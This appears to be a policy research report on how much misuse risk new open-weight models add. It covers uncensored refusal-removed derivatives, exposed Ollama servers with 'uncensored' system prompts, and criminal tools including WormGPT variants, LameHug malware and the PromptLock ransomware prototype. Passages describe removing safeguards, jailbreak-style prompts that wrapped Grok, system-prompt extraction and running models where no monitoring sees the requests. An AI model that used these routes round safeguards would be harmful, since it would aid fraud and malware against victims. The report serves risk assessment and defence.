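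| Model | Release | Weights at about 4 bits (GB) | GPQA | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 18 | 56 | 32 |
| R1's 32B distilled model | January 2025 | 18 | 62 | 41 |
| Qwen3 14B | April 2025 | 8 | 60 | 45 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 | 17 | 71 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 12 | 62 | 49 |

R1's distilled model was a clear advance for people with a large graphics card, scoring nine points higher on the combined index than the best earlier open model of its size. For them, gpt-oss-20b added nothing on either measure, because Alibaba had released a better model a week earlier.

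Alibaba's better model did not fit in 16 GB of memory at 4 bits. For users with that much memory, the best alternative on the index was Qwen3 14B, and gpt-oss-20b scored four points higher. On GPQA, gpt-oss-20b may have added nothing even for these users, since Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, with about 15 billion parameters, had scored 68.9 in April. The main advantages of gpt-oss-20b were probably that it ran faster, because it uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, and that its file was already compressed.

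### Buying, renting and using a hosted service

Someone who cannot run a model at home can rent a server to run it on, or send requests to a company that hosts it. The prices below are from 2025, except for the rent of $2 an hour per processor, which is an assumption. They show the rough scale of the costs, which may be quite different in late 2026.

| | Graphics card at home | Rented server | Hosted service |
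|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to start | Under $2,500, plus the rest of the computer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cost of use | Electricity | $16 an hour for eight processors | $1.10 per million tokens of output |
| Largest model at 4 bits | About 40 billion parameters | The full R1 | Whatever the company offers |
| Records held by others | None of the requests | Account and payment | Account, payment and possibly every request |

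At the hosted price Solaiman and colleagues gave for DeepSeek v3, $2,500 buys about 2.3 billion tokens of output. Kim's 3-bit model produced 89 tokens a second in a single session on a professional graphics card, and at that speed it would need nearly ten months of continuous running to produce as many. The home computer would also be running a much smaller model than the hosted one.

Renting is also cheap for short projects. Ten hours on the assumed server would cost $160, while buying eight H100 processors would cost about $200,000, enough to rent the server for 12,500 hours. Very few people would therefore buy a graphics card to save money on a single harmful project. Running a model locally is cheaper only for people who already own a suitable computer, but many do, having bought one for games or ordinary work.

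### Who gains from running a model at home

The stronger reasons for running a model locally are privacy and control. Zhao and colleagues name privacy rules in healthcare, finance and government among the reasons organisations want their own copy of R1. Privacy and control can also help someone who wants to misuse the model. No company sees the requests, so nobody can notice a suspicious series of questions, close the account or give records to the police. The model also works without an internet connection.

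These advantages matter most when the conversation would expose the person. Someone who wants illegal sexual material, or who is planning violence and asks for advice, may leave no other evidence until it is too late. A fraudster gains less because, although he can write his messages in private, he still has to send them and collect the money, and investigators can trace both.

Local use also matters for people who can't get or pay for an account. But many hosted chatbots are free, so a teenager with a gaming laptop and no bank card gains only if those services refuse his request or keep records that would deter him.

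A small version adds almost nothing for a group with money. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had a seven-figure budget and could have bought the hardware to run the full R1. A much poorer group could rent that hardware for an afternoon. The rental company would know who paid but might not read what the model wrote, so renting already avoids most of the monitoring that a hosted service might do.

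A small version is even less useful for difficult tasks. The distilled R1 was about eight points behind the full model in advanced science and seven behind in programming. Results on long programming tasks suggest that heavy compression often does the most damage on the kind of work an attacker would want an agent to do unattended for an hour. Someone who needs help with difficult tasks has good reason to rent the larger model, even though renting leaves a payment record. A small model is most useful for work it does well, such as writing and translating short texts, and by August 2025 several open models could do that on a laptop.

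## Uncensored derivatives: how packaging and software support spread them

An uncensored derivative is a copy of a model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Like any downloaded model, it needs a program that can run it. Even if anyone can download it, few people will use it until somebody converts it to a convenient format and a common program can load it.

### What engines and registries do

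*Llamas on the Web* (2026) and *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) describe how an inference engine works, in roughly these steps:

1. The engine reads its settings, loads the model's weights into memory and waits for a request.
2. When a request arrives, it reserves memory and processes the whole prompt.
3. It generates the answer one token at a time with the help of the key-value cache.

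vLLM is an engine for servers that handles many requests at once and can spread a large model over several processors. llama.cpp is mainly for personal computers. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's first LLaMA models on ordinary processors instead of expensive Nvidia cards. By March 2026 it supported 104 families of models and 17 kinds of hardware, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026).

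Ollama combines a program for running models with a registry, an online catalogue of ready-to-run models. *Flama* (2026) describes it as downloading, quantizing and locally serving models. Ollama relies on llama.cpp to run models locally. A programmer can build an application that sends requests to Ollama without learning much about file formats or memory.

### Why a new architecture has to wait

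A model's architecture is the design that determines how an engine combines its weights to produce an answer. *Llamas on the Web* explains that the files llama.cpp uses contain the weights and some descriptive data, while the architecture is in llama.cpp's code. Without that code, llama.cpp cannot load the file. On 2 April 2026, the newest packaged version of llama.cpp failed to load Google's Gemma 4 and stopped with the error "unknown model architecture". According to the discussion of the change in llama.cpp's *model: support gemma 4* (2026), the developers had added the necessary code just after preparing that version.

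Gemma 4 users waited only briefly for software support, but some architectures take much more work to support. DeepSeek's V4 models save memory by compressing the key-value cache. Some layers shrink it to about a quarter of its size and others to about 1/128, while keeping the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the cache takes 9.62 gibibytes, compared with an estimated 83.9 for a model built like DeepSeek's previous version. To achieve this saving, vLLM's developers had to write new code to store several kinds of cache together and compute with them efficiently.

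### Launch-day and delayed support

OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss to work in popular software from the start. On 5 August 2025, the day of the release, vLLM (2025) announced support for both models after working with OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD. Hugging Face listed llama.cpp and Ollama among the other programs that could run them, and Nvidia told owners of its gaming cards they could run gpt-oss-20b with either.

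DeepSeek V4 was available to people with servers well before it was easy to run at home. DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026). Nvidia reports that on launch day vLLM had instructions for running both. They were mainly for Nvidia's data-centre processors.

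The main version of llama.cpp could not run V4 at first. One early set of compressed copies, *DeepSeek V4 Pro · GGUF*, came with instructions to install a separate, modified version of the engine. *Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AMD Strix Halo* (2026), a blog post from 30 May, describes a setup that still used a custom version. By 1 July the main version supported Flash, and sokann had used it to make and publish a copy, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF*. The delay therefore lasted between five and ten weeks.

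Skilled users did not have to wait that long. The programmer antirez wrote a separate engine for V4 Flash, mainly for Apple computers with at least 96 GB of memory. Few people own such a machine, and the model fits in 96 GB only if it is compressed to an average of less than 2.7 bits per parameter. Most people's home hardware could not run V4, so earlier support in llama.cpp would not have helped them.

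An unfinished conversion can also be worse than no conversion. vLLM (2025) announced support for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next on 11 September 2025, while llama.cpp's support was still in development. In a Hugging Face discussion that SkyMind opened on *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, a team that converts models in bulk refused to package any Qwen3-Next models until llama.cpp's developers had finished. The team wrote that even the smaller models broke down after 139 tokens, barely a paragraph of text.

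People other than a model's developers often make it usable on home computers. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes to llama.cpp. Across the 69 model families with at least five changes, the median number contributed by the company that owned the model was zero. The project's core team made 34.4 per cent of the changes, and volunteers of unknown affiliation made 30.2 per cent. In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face, so the company that hosts most of these models now also employs the people who maintain the software.

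Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers of larger models to provide conversion scripts and tested code for running them on at least one type of hardware without Nvidia's software. This would make open models more useful to people without Nvidia hardware, but it would also shorten the wait for software support for anyone planning to misuse them. The added risk seems small if that wait is only a few weeks and a comparable older model already works.

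Removing refusals normally changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so software that runs the original can usually run an uncensored derivative without special code. The work that volunteers do for ordinary users also determines when these derivatives become easy to run.

### How many uncensored models there are

The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages where people publish files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant.

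| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

An "original" here means the first version without refusals, not the model that version was made from. About 41 per cent of all entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on many laptops.

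No person checked GPT-5's decisions against a reliable sample, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. Keyword searches also miss models whose publishers don't advertise them as uncensored. The overall scale is still plausible. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) worked from 8,608 repositories, and Lin and others, cited by 10a Labs, identified about 11,000 uncensored models by a different method.

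Sokhansanj also tested whether such models work as their publishers claim. On average, 20 representative modified models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. The publishers' claims are therefore usually accurate, although the modified models still refused about a quarter of the requests.

### Who makes the copies

Each original has about 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copying is very uneven. Other people have made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

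The people who remove refusals and the people who compress the resulting models are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models. Most published a single model, and only 24 per cent also redistributed models. Redistribution is much more concentrated, and three accounts are responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 364 of its conversions were in the uncensored set.

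10a Labs argues that these copies make uncensored models hard to remove, because taking down an original leaves the copies in place. The argument is convincing for takedowns of originals. Civitai users similarly saved thousands of banned image models and uploaded them elsewhere.

The study's evidence about removing a redistributor is weaker. One of the three large accounts, with its 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs says those copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many were re-uploaded, so it's unclear how much the removal achieved. Since compressing a model can take a single command, other people could probably replace the popular copies quickly, though they might not bother with the rest.

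Removing a bulk converter's account would also affect many people who have no interest in uncensored models. The account with 26,000 conversions mostly serves such users, and they would lose far more files than misusers would.

### Whether use follows ease of deployment

10a Labs searched GitHub to see what people built with these models and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with growth starting to accelerate in mid-2025.

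Producers published about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a new program automated much of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. The rise in applications came earlier, and 10a Labs links it to improvements in Ollama. It concludes that use depends more on how easily people can deploy a model than on how many models exist.

The dates show that the November jump did not start the rise in applications, but they are much weaker evidence that Ollama did. Language models in general were improving, and AI coding tools were making all kinds of software easier to write. 10a Labs does not compare the growth in applications using uncensored models with the growth in those using ordinary open models. If the latter also grew about fivefold over the same period, the growth in uncensored ones would need no special explanation.

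The supply of models had also grown before November, because models stay available after publication. At the average rate of 89 a month, producers would have published about 530 originals by the end of June 2024 and about 1,960 by the end of October 2025, nearly four times as many. Monthly applications rose about five- or sixfold, so the larger stock could explain some of the growth in applications, even though monthly output of models had not yet jumped.

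Neither number measures supply very well. An application usually needs only one suitable model, so the five-hundredth similar model adds little, while the first good one that fits on a laptop could add a lot. A better measure would be the quality of the best uncensored model that ordinary computers can run.

Ollama's popularity also suggests that easy deployment may increase the number of applications. Ollama appears in the descriptions of 43 per cent of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 per cent. But Ollama is a common way to run any local model, so it would probably appear often even if easy deployment had no such effect. A description may also mention Ollama only as one option.

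The strongest support for 10a Labs' conclusion is that one family of uncensored models appears in 30 per cent of the applications. The researchers attribute this mainly to its presence in Ollama's registry, which lets a programmer add it with one command. This explanation is plausible, but the family's creator has also published an unusually large number of models, and popular models are more likely to get into a registry. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether more applications adopt a model after it enters the registry, compared with similar models that never enter it.

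Ease of use and supply also overlap, because compressing a model both adds another file to the total and makes the model easier to run. Ollama needs such compressed versions, so its growth does not show that redistribution was unimportant. The evidence fits the narrower conclusion that uploading another original model does little for application developers unless somebody packages it conveniently.

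### What an application count leaves out

The number of repositories does not measure how many people use the applications. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects as bookmarks, or about seven each on average. Many were probably personal projects that nobody else ran. Applications built on one producer's models made up under 7 per cent of the total but had more than a third of the stars, so a ranking by number of applications may differ greatly from a ranking by number of users.

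The US public radio station WYSU (2026) points out that developers cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers, which makes actual use hard to observe. Public servers running Ollama provide some direct evidence, but it excludes everyone whose computer is not open to the internet.

The search may also have missed some applications and wrongly included others. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for a query, which cut off the results for some common Chinese and Japanese terms, and the study did not cover private code or Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site. The researchers began with 44,705 candidates, and the error rate of their classification is unknown. If it had wrongly accepted just 1 per cent of the unsuitable candidates, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would not belong there.

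10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. The category includes tools for hacking, fraud and creating malware, as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. 10a Labs classed the other 75 per cent of applications as "ambiguous", meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, someone could use a general chatbot to write a scam, or a crime novel without constant refusals.

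The 25 per cent figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the share of developers who advertised a harmful or unrestricted purpose. It does not show how many crimes anyone committed with the applications, or whether the criminals needed an uncensored model, since an ordinary one might have been able to do some of these tasks.

### New base models: addition or replacement

The share of new uncensored repositories built on Chinese base models rose from 1 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 80 per cent of the repositories built on Chinese models, and Meta's Llama for about half of those built on Western ones.

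A rising share of Chinese-based models could mean that producers switched from Llama to Qwen, or that they began altering Qwen while still altering Llama. Suppose, hypothetically, that they publish 50 Western-based models a month and almost no others, and that the Chinese-based share then rises to 55 per cent. If the total stays the same, the number of Western-based models falls to about 23. If that number stays at 50, the total grows to about 111. The number of uncensored models increases only in the second case.

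Chinese models had a large share by late 2025, but they had not driven out Western ones. Before November 2025, an average of 89 originals a month were published, so Western-based originals could not have averaged more than that. Afterwards the total was 338 a month. If 49 to 57 per cent of those were Western-based, as in the repositories generally, there were between 166 and 193 a month, about twice the highest average possible before November.

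This growth doesn't prove that Qwen increased the total number of uncensored models. Automation explains much of the increase after November, and producers might have altered even more Llama models if Qwen had not existed. Some replacement could also have happened earlier, when removing refusals took more skill and time, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

Automation makes replacement less likely from now on. Someone who can prepare only one model a week has to choose between an old family and a new one, but an automated program lets them do both. One producer altered models from 72 base families in 79 days. Producers' preferences also vary. The producer with 192 originals drew 61 per cent of them from Chinese families, while two other prolific producers drew 83 and 69 per cent of theirs from Western ones. 10a Labs thinks producers chose Qwen because it was widely used, not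 because they preferred Chinese models.

More derivatives do not necessarily mean more harm. A fraudster who already has an uncensored Llama benefits from an uncensored Qwen only if it is more capable, works better in the intended victims' language, or runs on a computer that cannot run the Llama version. 10a Labs counted the models people published but did not test whether the new ones met any of these conditions.

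## Exposed Ollama servers: what people run after newer models appear

Most people who run models on their own computers leave no public trace, but those who leave their servers open to the internet do. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone on the internet use it. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for exposed Ollama servers with Censys, a company that maps the internet, and published the results in *Silent Brothers* in January 2026.

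Over 293 days, the two companies made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (computers reachable at an internet address) in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the observations, while 36 per cent of hosts appeared only once. More than half were on fixed telecom networks, which include home broadband. Nearly half offered tool use, which lets a model run code or operate other software.

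### What the hosts had installed

Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or the days on which each host appeared. Many owners had more than one family, and 40,694 hosts had both Llama and Qwen2.

Most of the models were small and compressed. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 per cent of hosts. Q4_K_M, one of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats, appeared on 48 per cent of hosts. Of all the formats observed, 72 per cent were 4-bit and 19 per cent were 16-bit. Q4_K_M was the most common format on university networks, large clouds, small hosting companies and home connections. Owners may not have chosen it, since Ollama often supplies it by default.

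### Old models and new ones on the same disk

The scan apparently ran from March to December 2025. The table shows those months alongside release dates from *The ATOM Report* for the best-known 2024 release in each family.

| Family | 2024 release | Age in March 2025 | Age in December 2025 | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1, July | 8 months | 17 months | Llama 4, April 2025 |
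| Qwen2 | Qwen2.5, September | 6 months | 15 months | Qwen3, April 2025 |
| Gemma2 | Gemma 2, July | 8 months | 17 months | Gemma 3, March 2025 |

All three leading families date from 2024 or earlier, and each had a successor for most of the scan. This suggests that people switched slowly, but the ranking is only indirect evidence. SentinelLABS says the ranking stayed stable as the number of hosts grew, but does not give monthly figures for each family.

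A ranking for the whole period can put a model family first even after every host has stopped using it. If SentinelLABS had seen 100 hosts once a month for ten months, and every owner had replaced family A with family B after the sixth month, A would rank first with 600 observations to B's 400.

The family names are also broad. "Llama" and "qwen2" are llama.cpp's names for architectures. If SentinelLABS relied on them, "qwen2" includes Qwen2.5 and the distilled versions of R1 that DeepSeek built on it. Somebody who replaced Llama 3 with the Llama-based R1 in February 2025 would still be counted in the same family.

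Other results suggest that many owners did try new models. Reasoning models appeared on 26 per cent of hosts, and open ones were rare before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so about a quarter of owners had probably installed a model no more than a year old. Llama users had less reason to upgrade to Llama 4, because even its smaller model has 109 billion parameters and needs about 55 GB of memory at 4 bits.

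The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. Hosts on home networks tended to store more models than other hosts but were less often running one. People most likely added new models without deleting the old ones, so a list of installed models overstates how much they stuck with the old ones.

### Downloads and derivatives

Download and derivative counts cover many more people than the scan does. The download totals and monthly shares below come from *The ATOM Report*. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives the derivative counts for mid-2025. The 2026 counts come from a Hugging Face report published that August, as quoted by Constellation Research.

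| Family | Total downloads | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | All derivatives, mid-2025 | All derivatives, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942 million (March 2026) | 69% | 113,000 | 151,448 |
| Llama | 476 million (March 2026) | 11% | 27,000 | About 32,000 |
| DeepSeek | 128 million (January 2026) | – | 6,000 | – |
| gpt-oss | 106 million (May 2026) | – | – | – |

Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, while the scan was running. Llama's share of new derivatives had peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024. So developers who build on models had moved to Qwen well before the scan ended, but Llama was still the most common family on exposed hosts.

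The two counts of all derivatives may not use the same method. Constellation Research quotes growth of about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. That adds up to between 38,000 and 45,000 derivatives, which would account for the whole difference between the two columns and leave no growth for late 2025.

Alibaba's own figures are much higher. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. That is about 500 million downloads a month, whereas *The ATOM Report* counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February 2026. Alibaba may have included other download sites and kinds of model that *The ATOM Report* leaves out, so the article is unfair to Google and Meta when it compares Alibaba's total with their Hugging Face figures.

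### Why downloads overstate users

A download is any request for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it. A software project that tests its code 50 times a day and fetches a small model each time would generate 1,500 downloads a month even if nobody used the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that vLLM's automatic tests kept fetching OPT-125M, a model that hardly anyone used.

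Models with under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. One of these models, which converts text into numbers for search engines and similar software, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

Downloads can also understate use. A company that stores one copy and serves a million customers from it may count as a single download. Downloads of a converted copy don't count toward the original's total, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al.) found that three communities that repackage models accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads.

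Longpre and colleagues reduced the overcounting by counting at most one download of each model per user per day. By that count, DeepSeek's own uploads had 9.6 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and Qwen's had 4.6 per cent. Qwen is ahead of DeepSeek in the ATOM totals, but the two studies also cover different periods and sets of models.

Their other filter makes the data unsuitable for measuring how fast people switch. It excludes downloads of models more than a year old, on the grounds that better versions have normally appeared by then and that automatic software causes much of the remaining traffic. The filtered figures therefore omit anyone who deliberately kept using Llama 3.1 in late 2025, although unfiltered counts exaggerate the use of old models.

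### Whether a later equal model finds users

If people mostly stay with what they know, a new model that is no better than the old one will get little use. Some of the evidence supports this. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls the adoption of Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and other companies new to open models in 2025 "quite limited". Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) followed 15 notable releases from June and July 2026, which together had 4.3 million downloads in 30 days. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in September 2024, had 8.79 million on its own in a Hugging Face listing from June. Both counts cover 30 days, but some of the 15 new models had been available for less time than that.

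People switch models much faster on hosted services. OpenRouter passes users' requests to companies that host models, so users can switch by changing little more than a name in the request. According to *The ATOM Report*, Meta's share of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had a 27.2 per cent share by January 2026.

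*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also found rapid turnover in downloads. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were general-purpose models less than a year old. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 came out that year, and that 13 dated from 2022. The findings are compatible because the list of 25 includes models that do not write text, and software keeps downloading these automatically.

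gpt-oss-120b is the clearest exception to habit. OpenAI had argued that the model's biology capabilities were close to those of existing open models. After 180 days, it had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age, a ratio the ATOM researchers use to compare models fairly. Its size class had few popular models, and it benefited from OpenAI's name and from software support on the first day. A model can evidently attract many users without being clearly better than its rivals.

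A model can start slowly and still become popular. DeepSeek V3.2 had a ratio below one throughout the monitoring period, but by May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, almost as many as DeepSeek V3 and the fourth-highest total among the largest models.

Habit therefore seems to keep old models in use mainly on people's own machines, and even there many owners install new models alongside them. The evidence is too weak for a developer to assume that a second model of equal ability will go unused.

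### What a community adds

A popular model also becomes easier to use, because other people convert and adapt it. The AI Wire reports that 28,531 Qwen models have been converted to the file format llama.cpp uses, and Qwen's developers published only 54 of them. Qwen users therefore rarely need to know how to convert a model. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

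These counts show that other people do much of the work, but not how much less skill the user needs as a result. None of these studies tested whether a beginner gets further with a popular model than with an equally capable obscure one. Alibaba has also released more than 460 Qwen models in many sizes, so Qwen would have many derivatives even if each model were only moderately popular.

A large community seems to matter less on hosted services, where the hosting company does the technical work for users. DeepSeek had about 6,000 derivatives in mid-2025, less than a quarter of Llama's total, yet its V3 and R1 models handled up to 75.6 per cent of the open-model text on OpenRouter that June.

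The effect of community support on misuse depends on whether the earlier or the later model has it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of would-be fraudsters without technical skill can run a well-supported model, but only 5 per cent can run an equally capable model with the same benchmark scores and little support. If the well-supported model came first, and everyone who can run the later one can also run the earlier one, the later release adds nothing. If the poorly supported model came first, the later release raises the share who can run a model this capable from 5 to 30 per cent.

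Nobody can measure this effect on the day of release, because the community does not exist yet. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent two years later. A developer can roughly forecast the effect from the popularity of its earlier models. Alibaba could reasonably expect people to convert and explain a new Qwen model within days, while an unknown company could not.

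The data are stronger evidence that community help grows than that people stay loyal to old models. It is still uncertain whether that help makes much difference to someone who wants to do harm.

### Ordinary users and misusers

The scan provides little direct evidence about misuse. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1 per cent of the total, with standard "uncensored" system prompts, which are instructions placed before every conversation to remove the model's safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only prompts that a host revealed in its responses. The method would also miss derivatives that no longer refuse requests, because they need no such prompt.

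The prompts do not show what their owners wanted, and some owners might have copied them from a guide without much thought. The researchers examined how hosts were set up, which does not show what people asked the models to do.

The scan also misses many of the people who matter most. Someone who runs a model at home to keep criminal requests private has good reason to keep Ollama's default setting, which hides the server from the internet. The exposed hosts belong to people who were careless or deliberately shared access, and they may prefer quite different models.

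Ordinary users can still make misuse easier without intending to. SentinelLABS points out that an outsider can send requests to an exposed host for free, while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. About 5,000 hosts were both capable and reliable, with an average uptime of 87 per cent. A spammer who finds one doesn't need a graphics card or an account with a hosting company, which would create payment records. SentinelLABS describes this as an opportunity for attackers and gives no count of cases.

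An intruder on an exposed server will usually use whatever model the owner has installed. If owners keep only Llama and Qwen2, a later model of equal ability adds nothing for the intruder. If owners install the later model, the intruder can use it too, but gains only if it does the job better than the models already there. The gain would probably be slight for phishing messages and spam, which small models could already write.

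Popularity may also influence people who choose their own models. Someone with little skill is likely to follow the most common guide and download the most common copy, so what ordinary users adopt is a reasonable clue to what that person will run. It is a poor clue to what a skilled group will run, because the group can convert an obscure model itself and has good reason to choose whichever one works best.

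## Criminal chatbots and malware built on open models

A quarter of the applications built on uncensored models look malicious. Reports of specific chatbots, malware and break-ins are better evidence of what criminals do, and they often include the model's name.

In each case, the later model added nothing if the same person, with the same money and equipment, could have done as well with an open model that already existed. This is true even if the person used the later model for much of the work. The table includes two cases involving closed models, because criminals can choose those too.

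| Case | Date | Model | How people reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WormGPT chatbot | June 2023 | GPT-J (open) | Paid subscription |
| WormGPT variant from "xzin0vich" | October 2024 | Mixtral (open) | Chatbot on Telegram |
| WormGPT variant from "keanu" | February 2025 | Grok (closed) | Chatbot on Telegram |
| LameHug malware | July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open) | Hugging Face's hosted service |
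| PromptLock prototype | August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (open) | The researchers' own server |
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Reported June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | Closed services |
| Attempts on vulnerable servers | Reported July 2026 | DeepSeek (open) | An agent program |

### Chatbots for sale

WormGPT was a chatbot without safeguards that its creator advertised on an underground forum. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a study by the security company Cato Networks, reports that it ran on GPT-J, a small open model from 2021. The creator shut it down in August 2023, on the day a journalist identified him, but other sellers kept using the name. CyberScoop reports that they usually assemble these products from open models and other tools.

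Subscribers to the original WormGPT generally paid €60 to €100 a month, although anyone could download GPT-J for free. They were presumably paying someone else to set it up, which suggests that they were limited mainly by a lack of skill or patience. The open weights helped the seller build the product, and his customers benefited only by buying it from him.

Simonovich gained access to two later variants, and both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request. He identified the underlying models by getting the chatbots to reveal their system prompts. The prompt for xzin0vich's version included an instruction not to answer like the standard Mixtral model, which is a strong clue that it was built on Mixtral. The chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral, but this is weaker evidence, because a language model can learn facts about a well-known model in training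 and repeat them.

An earlier open model would probably have served xzin0vich just as well. He used Mixtral, which dates from 2023, though by October 2024 he could have chosen Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, so he evidently didn't need the newest model. Mixtral was a real improvement on GPT-J, but other open models could also have replaced GPT-J.

The seller of the other variant sent customers' requests to Grok instead of running an open model, with instructions meant to get around Grok's safeguards. xAI can stop this by closing the seller's account. A seller who downloads Mixtral avoids that risk because nobody can withdraw the copy, but any adequate open model offers the same security, so a second one adds little.

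### LameHug

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails to government bodies that carried a new kind of malware, LameHug. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), LameHug sent fixed written instructions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through Hugging Face's hosted service and ran the commands the model returned. Those commands collected information about the computer and copied documents. CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence.

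A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, but using a model had the advantage of hiding them from anyone scanning the file. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, a US research organisation, made this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. He called the operation "fairly primitive" and said people had scripted all of its control. His own team had already built a nearly identical prototype. Simonovich (2025), in *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, also considered the operation an experiment, partly because the code was so simple.

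Many earlier models that could write basic commands would therefore have been good enough. The attackers also used an older generation of Alibaba's models, even though Qwen3 had been out for three months. They have not publicly explained why they chose this model.

The attackers' means of access to the model probably mattered more than its coding ability. Hugging Face's service did the computing, so the malware could use a 32-billion-parameter model from victims' ordinary office computers. An equally capable model that no company hosted would have been much less convenient. Hosting also made the malware easier to disrupt, because the service could block its access. Simonovich counted about 270 access tokens for the service, and the attackers may have wanted spares in case Hugging Face cancelled some.

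### PromptLock

Three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET had not seen PromptLock in an actual attack. Two days after its announcement, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

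Criminals seldom explain their choice of model, but the research paper *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using only open models. The first is that cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the account. The second is that anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and repeat the attack. The researchers ran both sizes of gpt-oss through Ollama on a server with two professional graphics cards.

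In each test, the model had to find valuable files on a computer, write code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and compose a ransom note. The prototype started on a machine the researchers had already infected. It did not have to break in, spread to other computers or collect money, and those steps may well be harder for a criminal.

The two models failed in different ways. The researchers used no jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), and the larger model often refused to write code that displayed the contents of private files. It completed that step in 7 of 30 runs, compared with 28 for the smaller model. But the smaller model wrote fully correct encryption code in only one of the eight runs in which its encryption worked at all, while the larger model always got it right. Raz and colleagues say an attacker could allow for most of the errors when unlocking the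 files, but a few might make the files unrecoverable. Victims pay to get their files back, so this would be a problem for the criminal.

Having both models was therefore more useful than having either one alone, at least on these tasks. Someone with an uncensored derivative of the larger model would get little of that benefit, because they would have little need for the smaller one.

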